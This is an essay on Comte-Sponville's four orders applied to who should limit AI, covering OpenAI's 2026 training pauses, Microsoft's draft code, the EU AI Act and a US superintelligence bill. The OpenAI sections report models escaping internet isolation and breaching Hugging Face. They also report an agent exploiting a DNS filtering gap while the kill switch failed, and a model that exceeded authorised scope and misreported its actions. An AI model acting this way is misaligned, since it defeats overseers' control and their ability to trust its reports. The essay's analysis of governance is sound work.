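# André Comte-Sponville's four orders and the question of who should set limits on AI

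## The four orders and why technology cannot limit itself

André Comte-Sponville (born in Paris in 1952) is a French atheist and materialist philosopher whose best-known book is *A Small Treatise on the Great Virtues* (1995). He divides social life into four "orders": the techno-scientific, the legal-political, the moral and the ethical. Each order has its own logic and its own test of success, and one order's test cannot replace another's. For example, a parliament cannot make an invalid proof valid by voting for it, and a law can be in force even if it is unkind.

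Comte-Sponville uses the distinction between the four orders to argue that science, technology and the economy, which make up the first order, contain no reason to stop at any point. If people want them to stop, the limit has to come from outside, and first from law. The argument bears on the current question of whether engineers and companies can set limits on AI themselves or whether law and democratic politics must do it. He developed the argument with other cases in mind, mainly genetics and the market, so applying it to AI extends it beyond its original scope.

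### Where the distinction comes from

Comte-Sponville set out the four orders in January 1992 in *L'Expansion*, a French business magazine, in an essay that asks whether capitalism is moral. He reprinted it in the collection *Valeur et vérité* ("Value and Truth", 1994) and turned it into a book, *Le capitalisme est-il moral ?* (2004), subtitled "on some ridicules and tyrannies of our time". The revised and enlarged edition of 2009 added an afterword. Its German translation, *Kann Kapitalismus moralisch sein?* (2009), has four chapters. The second covers limits and the four orders, and the last covers the ways of confusing them. The translation also contains replies to three critics. Publishing political philosophy in a business magazine is consistent with his description of philosophy, in an interview with Charles (1998), *André Comte-Sponville ou l'art de l'entre-deux*, as reflection on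 the knowledge people already have, open in principle to everyone.

*Erkölcsös-e a kapitalizmus?*, the Hungarian translation of Comte-Sponville's essay, starts from the collapse of Soviet socialism, which left the West without the enemy that used to justify it. People were turning back to morality and trying to apply it everywhere, including in companies, where Comte-Sponville suspected that talk of ethics was mostly marketing. He saw two generations making opposite mistakes. His own, twenty years earlier, had thought that good politics was all the morality anyone needed. The young people of around 1990 expected morality alone to solve political problems, with food charities dealing with poverty, anti-racism with immigration, and humanitarian missions with world peace. He does not doubt their generosity, but he questions whether generosity has ever become a policy.

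To explain what went wrong in both cases, Comte-Sponville goes back to the seventeenth-century mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal. Pascal writes in the *Pensées* that the heart has its order and the mind has another, which works by principles and demonstrations. Nobody proves that he deserves love by listing the causes of love in order, and it would be ridiculous to try. In this technical sense, *ridicule* means confusing two orders. *Tyranny* is Pascal's word for the wish to dominate everywhere, including outside one's own order.

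Comte-Sponville illustrates tyranny with a king who wants to rule over minds and a factory owner who claims a right to his employees' love. The king can command obedience and the owner can command work, but neither is entitled to belief or affection. This mistake is tyranny when the person making it governs, and ridicule when his tyranny has failed or he has not yet had the chance to impose it. Pascal's examples separated heart from reason and mind from force. Comte-Sponville thinks each age confuses different orders, so he asks which ones people need to keep apart today.

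### The techno-scientific order

Comte-Sponville first used the name "techno-scientific order" while working with doctors on bioethics. He then widened it to include the techniques of production, selling and management, and the social sciences, including economics. This puts the economy in the same order as biology and engineering, so he means his arguments about laboratories to apply to markets as well. He classifies it this way because economic mechanisms, like physical ones, work as they do whether or not anyone approves, and he concludes that capitalism is neither moral nor immoral. The classification is open to dispute, since a market also depends on laws of property and contract.

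Everything inside this order is a matter of fact. Comte-Sponville cites the logician Rudolf Carnap's remark that there are no morals in logic, and Ludwig Wittgenstein's image, from his lecture on ethics, of a big book that contains every true statement but no absolute judgement of value. He accepts that a logician ought not to fake a proof and that biologists and economists need ethics, but no logical proof establishes the logician's duty, and biology does not explain why a biologist should behave well. People who work in the first order have these duties as members of other orders.

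The opposition between the possible and the impossible gives the order its structure. In technology, it separates what people can do from what they cannot, and in science, it separates claims that may be true from claims that are certainly false. This boundary keeps moving, because experience refutes theories that everyone believed and somebody will do tomorrow what no engineer can do today. It marks how far science and technology have got but cannot hold them back, since progress in this order consists of moving it.

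So there is no scientific reason to slow down science, and no technical reason to restrict technology. Genetics cannot determine where genetic manipulation should stop, and biology and chemistry cannot determine what respect people owe to life or to the dead. Child labour in the nineteenth century followed the law of the market, and nobody could have found a purely economic reason to call it intolerable. Comte-Sponville also mentions a well-known economist who said that the price of cocoa had long been indecently low. He accepts the complaint but points out that decency is not an economic concept.

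If people leave the technical order to its own momentum, Comte-Sponville expects knowledge to keep growing, which he welcomes, and everything technically possible to happen, which he finds more worrying. Writers on technology often call the second idea Gabor's law, after the physicist Dennis Gabor. The 1992 essay states it without naming Gabor, as a principle any specialist would recognise. Its example is genetic manipulation.

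### The argument for an external limit

Comte-Sponville does not number his steps, but the argument runs like this:

1. The only opposition inside the techno-scientific order is between what is possible, or possibly true, and what is not.
2. That line moves as knowledge and technique advance, so it cannot stop their advance.
3. The order therefore contains no scientific, technical or economic reason to leave a possible thing undone.
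4. If nothing else intervenes, people will do whatever is technically possible.
5. Some of what is possible is unacceptable, and some of it puts the very existence of humanity at stake.
6. Anyone who refuses that outcome must therefore limit the order from outside.

The first three steps follow almost directly from his definition of the order. If the order contains only facts, and facts alone never settle what anyone should do, then it can contain no reason to stop. András Dékány, who introduces the Hungarian translation, connects this with the central thesis of *Valeur et vérité*, that truths hold for everyone but prescribe nothing, while values have force only for people who desire what they prescribe. Many philosophers would disagree, because they think some moral claims are true in the same way as scientific ones. They could still accept most of the argument, since a moral truth about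 genetic manipulation would not be a finding of genetics.

In technical terms, the risk that a bridge will collapse is a reason to design a better bridge. It becomes a reason to build no bridge at all only if somebody makes the value judgement that the lives at risk matter more than the crossing. So the fact that nobody builds a bridge that is sure to collapse doesn't show that engineering has its own rules for stopping.

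Step 4 is a prediction, and as stated it is too strong. Many possible things never happen because they cost too much or nobody wants them. This weakens the slogan more than the argument, which requires only that people will be willing to pursue some unacceptable possibilities. High cost won't prevent something unacceptable if it is also profitable.

The conclusion also leaves open who should impose the limit. Comte-Sponville answers that only law, which "for us" means democracy, can effectively limit genetic manipulation or the free play of supply and demand. He says little to defend the word "effectively", but what he later writes about morality suggests a reason. A moral duty works through a person's conscience and carries no penalty, so it restrains only the geneticist who accepts it, whereas a law also applies to a less scrupulous colleague. In his foreword to Besnier's *L'avenir du posthumanisme*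 (2023), he similarly leaves individual decisions about remaking human beings by technology to morality, and collective ones to politics and law.

### Why law needs a limit as well

Legally, the legal-political order distinguishes what the law allows from what it forbids. Politically, it distinguishes those who can make the law from those who must obey it, though in a republic, as Rousseau saw, they are the same individuals. One could stop at this order and let the people control technology with no limit on their own power. Comte-Sponville expects his readers to want this and to ask why anyone would limit democracy.

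He replies with an episode from his teaching. He once gave his third-year students in political philosophy the essay question "Does the people have every right?" Nearly all of them wrote that it did, with quotations from Hobbes, Spinoza and Rousseau on the sovereign, and he found their good democratic conscience a little chilling. In that case, he told them, the people has the right to oppress its minorities, to vote for antisemitic laws, to practise eugenics or legal murder and to start wars of aggression. Hitler, he reminded them, came to power democratically. (More exactly, President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor as the leader of the largest party in parliament.)

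The students answered that the constitution forbids such things. But a democratic constitution also lays down how citizens can change it, and if they could not, the judges would be sovereign instead. A majority that is determined enough can therefore remove any clause, so democracy has no democratic limits. In *O marketing e a moralidade*, an essay that applies the four orders to marketing, Carneiro and Leal (2024) draw the same point from the book, that citizens may not break the laws but can change them.

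Law resembles technology less closely than Comte-Sponville suggests. Unlike genetics, law is full of prohibitions, and courts and entrenched rights can hold a majority back for a long time. Germany's constitution even puts some principles beyond amendment, which by his reasoning makes German judges sovereign over voters on those principles. He does establish the more modest claim that legality alone cannot make a decision right, and that where citizens can lawfully remove every barrier, something other than law has to keep them from doing so.

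His second example is an individual who does everything the law requires and denies himself only what it forbids. No law forbids selfishness, hatred or contempt, or lying outside special settings such as commerce. Comte-Sponville calls this man a law-abiding scoundrel, because he could be a thorough liar and egoist without committing an offence.

### Morality and love

The moral order, which is based on the opposition between good and evil, or duty and prohibition, limits law. Morality is a matter of individual conscience, with no promise of reward or threat of punishment. Comte-Sponville identifies it with Kant's categorical imperative, the command to act only on principles that one could will everyone to follow. His model is Antigone, who in Sophocles' play defies King Creon's decree to bury her brother.

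Morality in this sense gives nobody a veto over legislation. Comte-Sponville contrasts it with the morality of fundamentalists and censors, who want to govern everyone else's conscience. Morality as he understands it influences politics through individuals who judge for themselves and sometimes disobey, as members of the French Resistance did when they chose to break Vichy laws rather than accept dishonour.

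Comte-Sponville thinks morality is not enough, but he does not think it needs a limit in the way that technology and law do. A scoundrel can obey every law, but nobody becomes a scoundrel by doing all his duties, even if many scoundrels moralise. Duty presupposes constraint and the temptation to do otherwise. If someone always did his duty, never did more, and was content with that, other people would have nothing to fear from him, but they might not be able to expect the best from him. Comte-Sponville notes that our culture, rightly or wrongly, calls such a man a Pharisee.

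This is why he adds the ethical order, which completes morality without restricting it. He uses "ethics" in his own sense, to mean what people do gladly, out of love, rather than because they must. The 1992 essay gives this order no pair of opposites. Carneiro and Leal report that in the book the pair is joy and sadness, and the love includes love of truth, freedom and humanity. They add that the ethical order serves more to motivate individuals than to regulate the system. The fourth order is therefore the wrong place to look for rules about technology.

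Love needs no limit, according to Comte-Sponville, because infinite love is hardly a danger that people face. He later qualifies this by saying that the ban on incest shows that love does not permit everything. He is willing to add an "order zero" of nature below the four, containing all the others. Religious believers may want to add a supernatural order above them. He declines to do so, citing Abraham, who was ready to kill his son at God's command, against law, morality and love together.

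### Barbarism and angelism

The orders form a hierarchy, so people can confuse them in two directions. One is *barbarism*, the tyranny of the lower, which makes a higher order obey a lower one. Comte-Sponville calls it technocratic barbarism when experts decide in place of citizens and their representatives, and liberal barbarism when the market does. Both hand politics over to the first order. The book then covers political and moralising barbarism.

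Democracy has its own form of barbarism, which begins when people let a vote decide what is good and evil. On that view, euthanasia would be wrong because French law prohibits it, and abortion would be acceptable because French law permits it. Comte-Sponville thinks this misreads the Veil law, the 1975 statute that legalised abortion in France. In his account, the legislature wanted to end the tragedy of clandestine abortions, and otherwise declared abortion a moral problem for individuals rather than a problem for the state. A woman may still refuse an abortion on moral grounds, and a doctor may feel a duty to help a patient die even though the law forbids it.

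*Angelism*, the tyranny of the higher, is the attempt to cancel the logic of a lower order in the name of a higher one. The German edition renders it as *Blauäugigkeit*, roughly "starry-eyed naivety". One of the essay's examples is Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics with state backing, as though political will could overrule biology. Another is a referendum on whether the Holocaust took place. Comte-Sponville argues that the deniers would win by obtaining such a vote, even if they lost the count, because it would turn a question for historians, who have archives and testimony to examine, into a question of opinion. The young people who expected charity to take the place of policy made the error of moral angelism.

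The same person usually has to act in several orders at once, and Comte-Sponville accepts that their demands can conflict. He gives the example of a famous doctor who publicly announces that he practises euthanasia. Comte-Sponville thinks this is no scandal, provided that the doctor accepts the legal penalty as well as the moral responsibility. He thinks the scandal is that the state neither punishes the doctor nor changes the law, which Comte-Sponville would like changed. He asks what remains of law and democracy if courts apply a law only when it suits them.

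The orders can influence each other while remaining distinct. A higher order can have a representative in a lower one, to moderate it without taking it over. Professional codes such as the Hippocratic oath bring the demands of society into medicine, and equity brings morality into the courtroom. A lower order can also serve a higher one, as when scientists advise a government. This is not barbarism as long as the government, not the experts, makes the decision. Comte-Sponville offers no general rule for how far a government should restrict a technology or a market. The people or their leaders decide politically, individuals decide morally, and nothing proves that the majority is right.

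Comte-Sponville ranks the orders twice, once by value and once by dependence. For an individual, politics ranks above the economy, morality above politics, and love above morality. For a society, the lower orders come first, because love depends on moral and legal rules, and law depends on the production of what people need to live. He takes this second ranking from Marx and Freud, and observes from it that groups tend to slide downwards, as love turns into morality, morality into legality, and politics into technique. Only individuals climb back up, and he knows of two forces that help them, love and courage.

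## AI companies that limit their own models

In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, twice stopped training its most capable models and then held back a model it had planned to release in October. In September Microsoft drafted a code that puts human control of its models ahead of their capabilities. These actions look like counterexamples to Comte-Sponville's claim, since the companies seem to have found their own reasons not to do things they could do. He has not discussed them, so any analysis of them using the four orders is an application of his scheme, not a report of his view.

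### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, the models got past the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Weeks later, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

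OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy next, and put its largest planned training run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company explained that its safeguards had to stay ahead of the risks, and admitted that strengthening them had brought great cost and delay to its research. Monitoring alone added about a fifth to the computing power that the monitored models used.

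OpenAI had already adopted an internal policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development as well as at release for a model that reaches the Critical level. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the policy had committed the company to pausing at that point, and OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

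The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. An agent, a model that acts through software tools, was working on a training task in a closed environment. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used the gap to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026), and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models while it looked for the cause and closed the gap.

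On 18 November OpenAI described its revised safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes them in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The safeguards include a central "Control Room" that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researcher who wrote the program gave it no way to halt.

Engineers measured what Astra could do, built the monitors that caught the September agent, and added a faster way of stopping after the automatic one had failed. But test results don't determine how much danger is acceptable. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model that month with stronger safeguards. Better engineering made the difference between August and September, but the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and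 someone still had to judge whether they did because no instrument measures that.

OpenAI's rule for handling alerts is a similar mixture. When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Engineers can build the alarm, but stopping when in doubt is a choice about the burden of proof, and a company in more of a hurry could use the same alarm but let the activity continue until a breach was confirmed.

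The authority to stop doesn't come from engineering either. Under the framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. An engineer who ends a run uses a power this structure gave her. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in the regulation of AI, including the two that engineering doesn't fill: a definition of acceptable risk and a power to stop.

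### A model that failed its tests

GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case for Comte-Sponville, because rejecting a faulty product is part of ordinary engineering. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and one on reporting the actions it had taken.

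One could say that the model did not work. A tool that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is a bad tool, just as a clock that runs fast is a bad clock, and an engineer can reject it without a moral theory. This fairly describes how engineers think, since a technique has a purpose and can be judged by how well it serves that purpose.

Somebody has to choose the purpose, however. GPT-6.1 Astra was an improvement by the standard of persistence, but OpenAI held it back because it also wanted a model that keeps to what people have authorised. Besides, a faulty model, like an unsafe bridge, only gives engineers a reason to build a better one. OpenAI did this with the September agent, abandoning that model and planning a new training run with improvements to its alignment, meaning how far it behaves as its developers intend.

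OpenAI did run into a purely technical limit that month. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much of its computing capacity. The pause in training was different because OpenAI had the means to continue and decided not to.

### Is the claim true by definition?

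Comte-Sponville would probably say that people at OpenAI stopped for legal, moral or commercial reasons, and that technology itself gave them no reason to stop. All three are plausible. The Hugging Face breach had led to a Senate investigation, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had warned that companies lacked adequate safeguards for the most capable systems, and a company whose products break into other people's computers risks losing customers.

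The commercial reasons are a problem for Comte-Sponville's claim that the techno-scientific order cannot limit itself, because he puts the economy in the same order as technology. If OpenAI held back a model because customers would not trust it, then the order did limit itself, or one part of it limited another. He could reply that an economic reason for restraint lasts only as long as restraint is profitable. That claim is weaker, but it is still a reason not to rely on the market.

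The claim that technology never limits itself also risks being circular. Whenever an engineer stops, a defender of Comte-Sponville could reply that she stopped as a citizen or as a moral person. Nothing a company did could then count against the claim, which would only reflect how he uses the word "technology". The definition still has some use because it separates a measurement from a decision that people easily confuse with it, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to rely on OpenAI's pauses.

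Two claims remain that could turn out to be wrong. One is that knowing how a model works gives nobody a special right to decide which risks other people must run. A defender of expert rule would argue that only specialists understand the risks well enough to weigh them. OpenAI does not make that argument. Its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules", and he asks for democratically accountable standards instead.

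Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If such a body replaced legislation, it would be barbarism in Comte-Sponville's sense. Lehane says that industry standards should complement mandatory ones rather than replace them, and on those terms the body would not be barbarism.

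The second surviving claim is a prediction. Companies that compete with one another will not reliably keep a costly limit unless something outside the competition holds them to it. Anyone can test this without first settling which order a motive belongs to, and the record so far mostly supports it:

- Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its control of them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes.
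- OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its own safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*.
- Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting in September, but such an agreement would be hard to reach. His support for a slowdown has also helped to provoke an antitrust lawsuit, TechSpot reports, so competition law may stand in the way of companies that want to restrain themselves together.

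OpenAI did accept expensive delays in a fast-moving market and kept the promise in its framework, which is more than a cynic would have predicted. But one pause lasted two weeks and the other eleven days, and the company resumed training after each. The pauses show that a company can slow down for a time, but they are weak evidence that it would give up a profitable technology for good, or hold out for a year while a rival pulled ahead.

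### Kant's shopkeeper and Microsoft's code

Comte-Sponville's view of company ethics depends on an example from Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. Kant points out that this doesn't show the shopkeeper acts from duty, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. His conduct conforms to duty, but if he is honest only to keep his customers, it has no moral worth.

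In *Le capitalisme est-il moral ?*, Comte-Sponville criticizes the slogan that ethics pays. If honesty is profitable, a company needs only self-interest to be honest, and its managers are selling well, which is their job. He doesn't object to this, only to calling it morality. In his view, a company has interests and legal constraints but no conscience, so the people who work in it need to use their own.

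Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) in THE Journal, a magazine on technology in education. The draft requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. At the time of the article, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intended a revised version to guide development from 2027.

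Engineers will have to find out how to train a model to accept shutdown and how to check that it does. But Microsoft's decision to prefer a model that stops when told to over one that gets more done is a judgement about what matters, which engineers could not have discovered in a laboratory. The draft also leaves open the political question of whether "human control" means control by the customer, by Microsoft or by a public authority, who may want different things.

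On Comte-Sponville's account, the code would be like the shopkeeper's fixed price. Businesses have good reason to prefer software that they can switch off, so Microsoft can adopt the ranking out of self-interest alone. OpenAI openly makes a commercial case for safety, with Lehane calling strong safeguards "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption". These motives don't make the rules worse, because a model that accepts shutdown is just as useful to the person shutting it down if the company built it that way for profit.

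A company's motive matters when its interest and its duty conflict. If large customers began to pay for agents that quietly get around obstacles, a code based on customer demand would lose its support, while one based on conviction might survive. Outsiders cannot easily tell which kind of code a company has, and Kant thought that people cannot be certain even of their own motives. His example of the shopkeeper therefore gives the public a reason to want laws, which are meant to work whatever a company's motive is, but no way to grade companies by their sincerity.

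Comte-Sponville may be too quick to deny that companies have duties of their own. Some philosophers hold that an organisation with settled procedures for gathering reasons and making decisions can itself bear responsibility. OpenAI's chain from advisory group to leadership to board looks like such a procedure. If these philosophers are right, a company could act from duty, though competitors and investors would still put pressure on it to act otherwise.

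### Whether the orders can be separated

Yvon Quiniou and Lucien Sève, two French philosophers in the Marxist tradition, reject the division between orders that all of this relies on. For Quiniou, an economy consists of things people do to one another, such as hiring, paying, owning and dismissing, and these practices can be judged morally, unlike gravity. Sève built his philosophy on Marx's thesis that the human essence is the ensemble of social relations. On this view, the laws of the market are regularities of one social arrangement, which people made and could replace, and classifying them as technical hides the fact that the arrangement is a choice.

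Comte-Sponville replied to his critics in the 2009 edition, which keeps his thesis that capitalism is amoral. He argues that only persons can be moral or immoral, and that nobody is in charge of a market. Supply and demand set prices without anyone having to intend them. Politics can still limit the market, but in his terms it does so from outside.

This defence is weaker for AI than for the price of cocoa. Nobody sets the world price of cocoa, but identifiable people approve a training run, and a small number of companies carry out the largest ones. When developers decide which behaviour to reward in training, or whether a test should measure persistence or obedience to limits, they build a view of what is desirable into the model. The "Critical" threshold is part measurement and part value judgement, since OpenAI had to decide which abilities were worrying enough to count as critical. Quiniou's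 and Sève's objection therefore has real force here, because much of what looks like the technical order consists of moral and political decisions already made.

A defender of Comte-Sponville can answer that the orders are kinds of question, and that several kinds can apply to the same object. Whether a model accepts shutdown is a factual question, even though engineers trained it to do so because of someone's values. This answer fits Comte-Sponville's remark that the same person acts in several orders at once, and it keeps the distinction between what a test measures and what people ought to do about the result.

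Treating the orders as kinds of question also creates a problem for Comte-Sponville's prediction that the techno-scientific order, left to its own momentum, will do everything possible. A kind of question can't have momentum. The momentum comes from companies, laboratories and investors, which always act within some law and with some idea of what is good. The prediction is then about how particular institutions behave under competition, and it needs support from evidence like OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's withdrawn promise, not just from the definition of the orders.

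The objection is less of a problem for the conclusion that politics should decide. Quiniou and Sève want more of the economy to come under political and moral judgement. If developers already make political choices when they set a threshold or rank control above capability, citizens have a claim to take part in those choices, whether or not technology forms an order of its own.

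## Laws that forbid what AI makes possible

In June 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, whose Article 5 forbids certain uses of AI outright. Most of these uses are technically possible, and several could be profitable. Article 5 is therefore a good test of Comte-Sponville's claim that law can stop what nothing within technology would stop. This analysis is again an application of his four orders.

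### What the AI Act forbids

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, lists nine prohibited practices:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways that cause such harm
- social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits
- collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
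- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to deduce such things as race, political opinions or sexual orientation
- identifying people in public places in real time for the police, with exceptions such as the search for missing persons
- generating intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

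Under *Chapter XII* of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that breaks one of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A year later, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, and many national bodies shared responsibility for enforcing them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Commission's AI Office now supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest.

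The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced the ninth ban in response to the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nudes. Since 2 December 2026, the ban has prohibited providers from selling systems made for this purpose, or systems that foreseeably produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards. The regulation also postponed the Act's rules for many high-risk uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, until December 2027.

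Article 5 restricts selling and using AI but barely restricts research. The Act does not apply to systems built solely for scientific research, or to development and testing before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The 2026 regulation adds that the ban on intimate images "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. This is close to the external limit that Comte-Sponville describes, since engineers may find out what is possible and the law restricts how people use it. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where the state would have had to limit itself.

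### Social scoring in the four orders

Suppose a company sells letting agencies a system that analyses two years of applicants' social media posts and shopping records and gives each applicant a reliability score. In the techno-scientific order, engineers can test how often the system is wrong and whether people with low scores miss more rent payments. If the score predicts nothing, an agency has a technical reason not to buy it, but only until someone builds a better one. An accurate score is a more attractive product, so technical success gives nobody a reason to stop selling or using such systems.

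In the legal-political order, Article 5 forbids AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time from their social behaviour or personal characteristics, but only if the score leads to certain kinds of bad treatment. The treatment must either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to what the person did. Refusing someone a flat because of her posts and purchases would probably meet the first condition. If the score used only her record of paying rent, the contexts would be related, but rejecting her permanently over one late payment might well be disproportionate. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

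The first part of the ban applies even to accurate scores. "Unrelated" presumably refers to parts of life that people have good reason to keep apart, such as what they say to friends and where they may live. It can hardly mean statistically unrelated, because then the rule would cover only scores that do not work. Legislators could not have learned from any data set which parts of life people have good reason to keep apart.

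The moral order begins to matter where the law sets no limits. The Act places no obligations on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a man could have a chatbot score his friends on years of messages, then drop everyone below a certain mark. There is nothing wrong with choosing his friends or remembering who failed to repay a loan. But if he could not accept his friends secretly scoring him the same way, then by Kant's test he should not do it to them. An engineer in the EU faces a more serious case if her employer sells a scoring system only for use outside the EU, which the Act does not appear to cover. She would break no law by building it, but she would still have to ask whether she should.

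The ethical order concerns what people do gladly for someone else's sake. A housing officer who sees an applicant's low score can obey the law by ignoring the score, and can do her duty by giving the applicant a fair hearing. If she also cares about him, she may ask what went wrong and help him find a flat that he can keep, but no law could require her to want to. A landlord who is generous to his best tenants so that they will stay is acting for his own good. Comte-Sponville borrows from Thomas Aquinas the distinction between loving others for our own good and loving them for theirs, and raises it with a manager who had told him that there was more love in his company than one would think.

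### The American bill against superintelligence

The EU's bans mostly concern uses of AI, but the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid Americans to build superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It has not become law.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place. The agency would monitor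 the most advanced systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

The sponsors' reasoning resembles Comte-Sponville's. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), Sanders says that the people, not a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs", must determine humanity's future. Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that some employees of the leading AI companies support the bill.

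Critics object to the definition and to the permanence of the ban. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' press release supports this, since it lists the ability to subvert shutdown commands among the grounds for a ban and also describes AI systems that have already escaped their developers' control. The summary's wording is "match or exceed", whereas Cappelletti describes a system that exceeds human ability, and the difference could decide whether today's best models are legal. Sanders and Casar could answer that the ban is all the more urgent if dangerous systems already exist, but people who risk 20 years in prison need to know in advance what the law forbids.

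The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, agrees with much of the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency, which he recommended to the Senate in 2023, and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. He opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone.

The two laws also illustrate the objection that legislators act too late. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) reports that the EU agreed on its amendments only five months after the Commission proposed them. That is quick for EU legislation, but nudification apps were already widely used, and the ban took effect another seven months later.

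A late law can still last if it describes a practice instead of a technique. The rule on social scoring mentions no particular type of model, so a company would have to follow it even after switching to far more advanced software. The EU also has to keep the list of bans under review, and has already extended it once. This answers the objection for harms that happen to one person after another, because a late ban still protects the next person, but not for a disaster that nobody could reverse. Sanders and Casar want to act before such a disaster, which makes their law vaguer. The EU could describe nudification apps precisely, because the apps already existed, but the American bill has to define its target by comparing it with human beings.

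### What experts and voters can decide

Another version of the objection is that legislators understand too little about AI. Most of them could not explain how a scoring system works, and they depend on specialists to tell them how often it makes mistakes or whether a safeguard is effective. Both laws provide for expert advice. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and the national authorities, and the American agency would have an advisory board.

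Comte-Sponville stops at advice because he thinks values are not truths and cannot be derived from knowledge. As András Dékány explains in his introduction to Comte-Sponville's essay, if values were truths, there could be a science of action, and those who had mastered it could prescribe to everyone else. Power would belong to people who know, like the philosopher-kings in Plato's *Republic*, and elections would be pointless, since a vote cannot decide what is true. All 60 experts might agree that a score predicts missed rent, but that would not settle whether someone should lose a home over her posts, and experts have no more authority on that question than other citizens.

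Comte-Sponville extends the French idea of *laïcité*, the separation of religion from the state, to science and morality. A "Party of Truth", he writes, would be ridiculous in opposition and tyrannical in power. By definition, a majority cannot consist of the wisest or most virtuous people, but it still has to decide.

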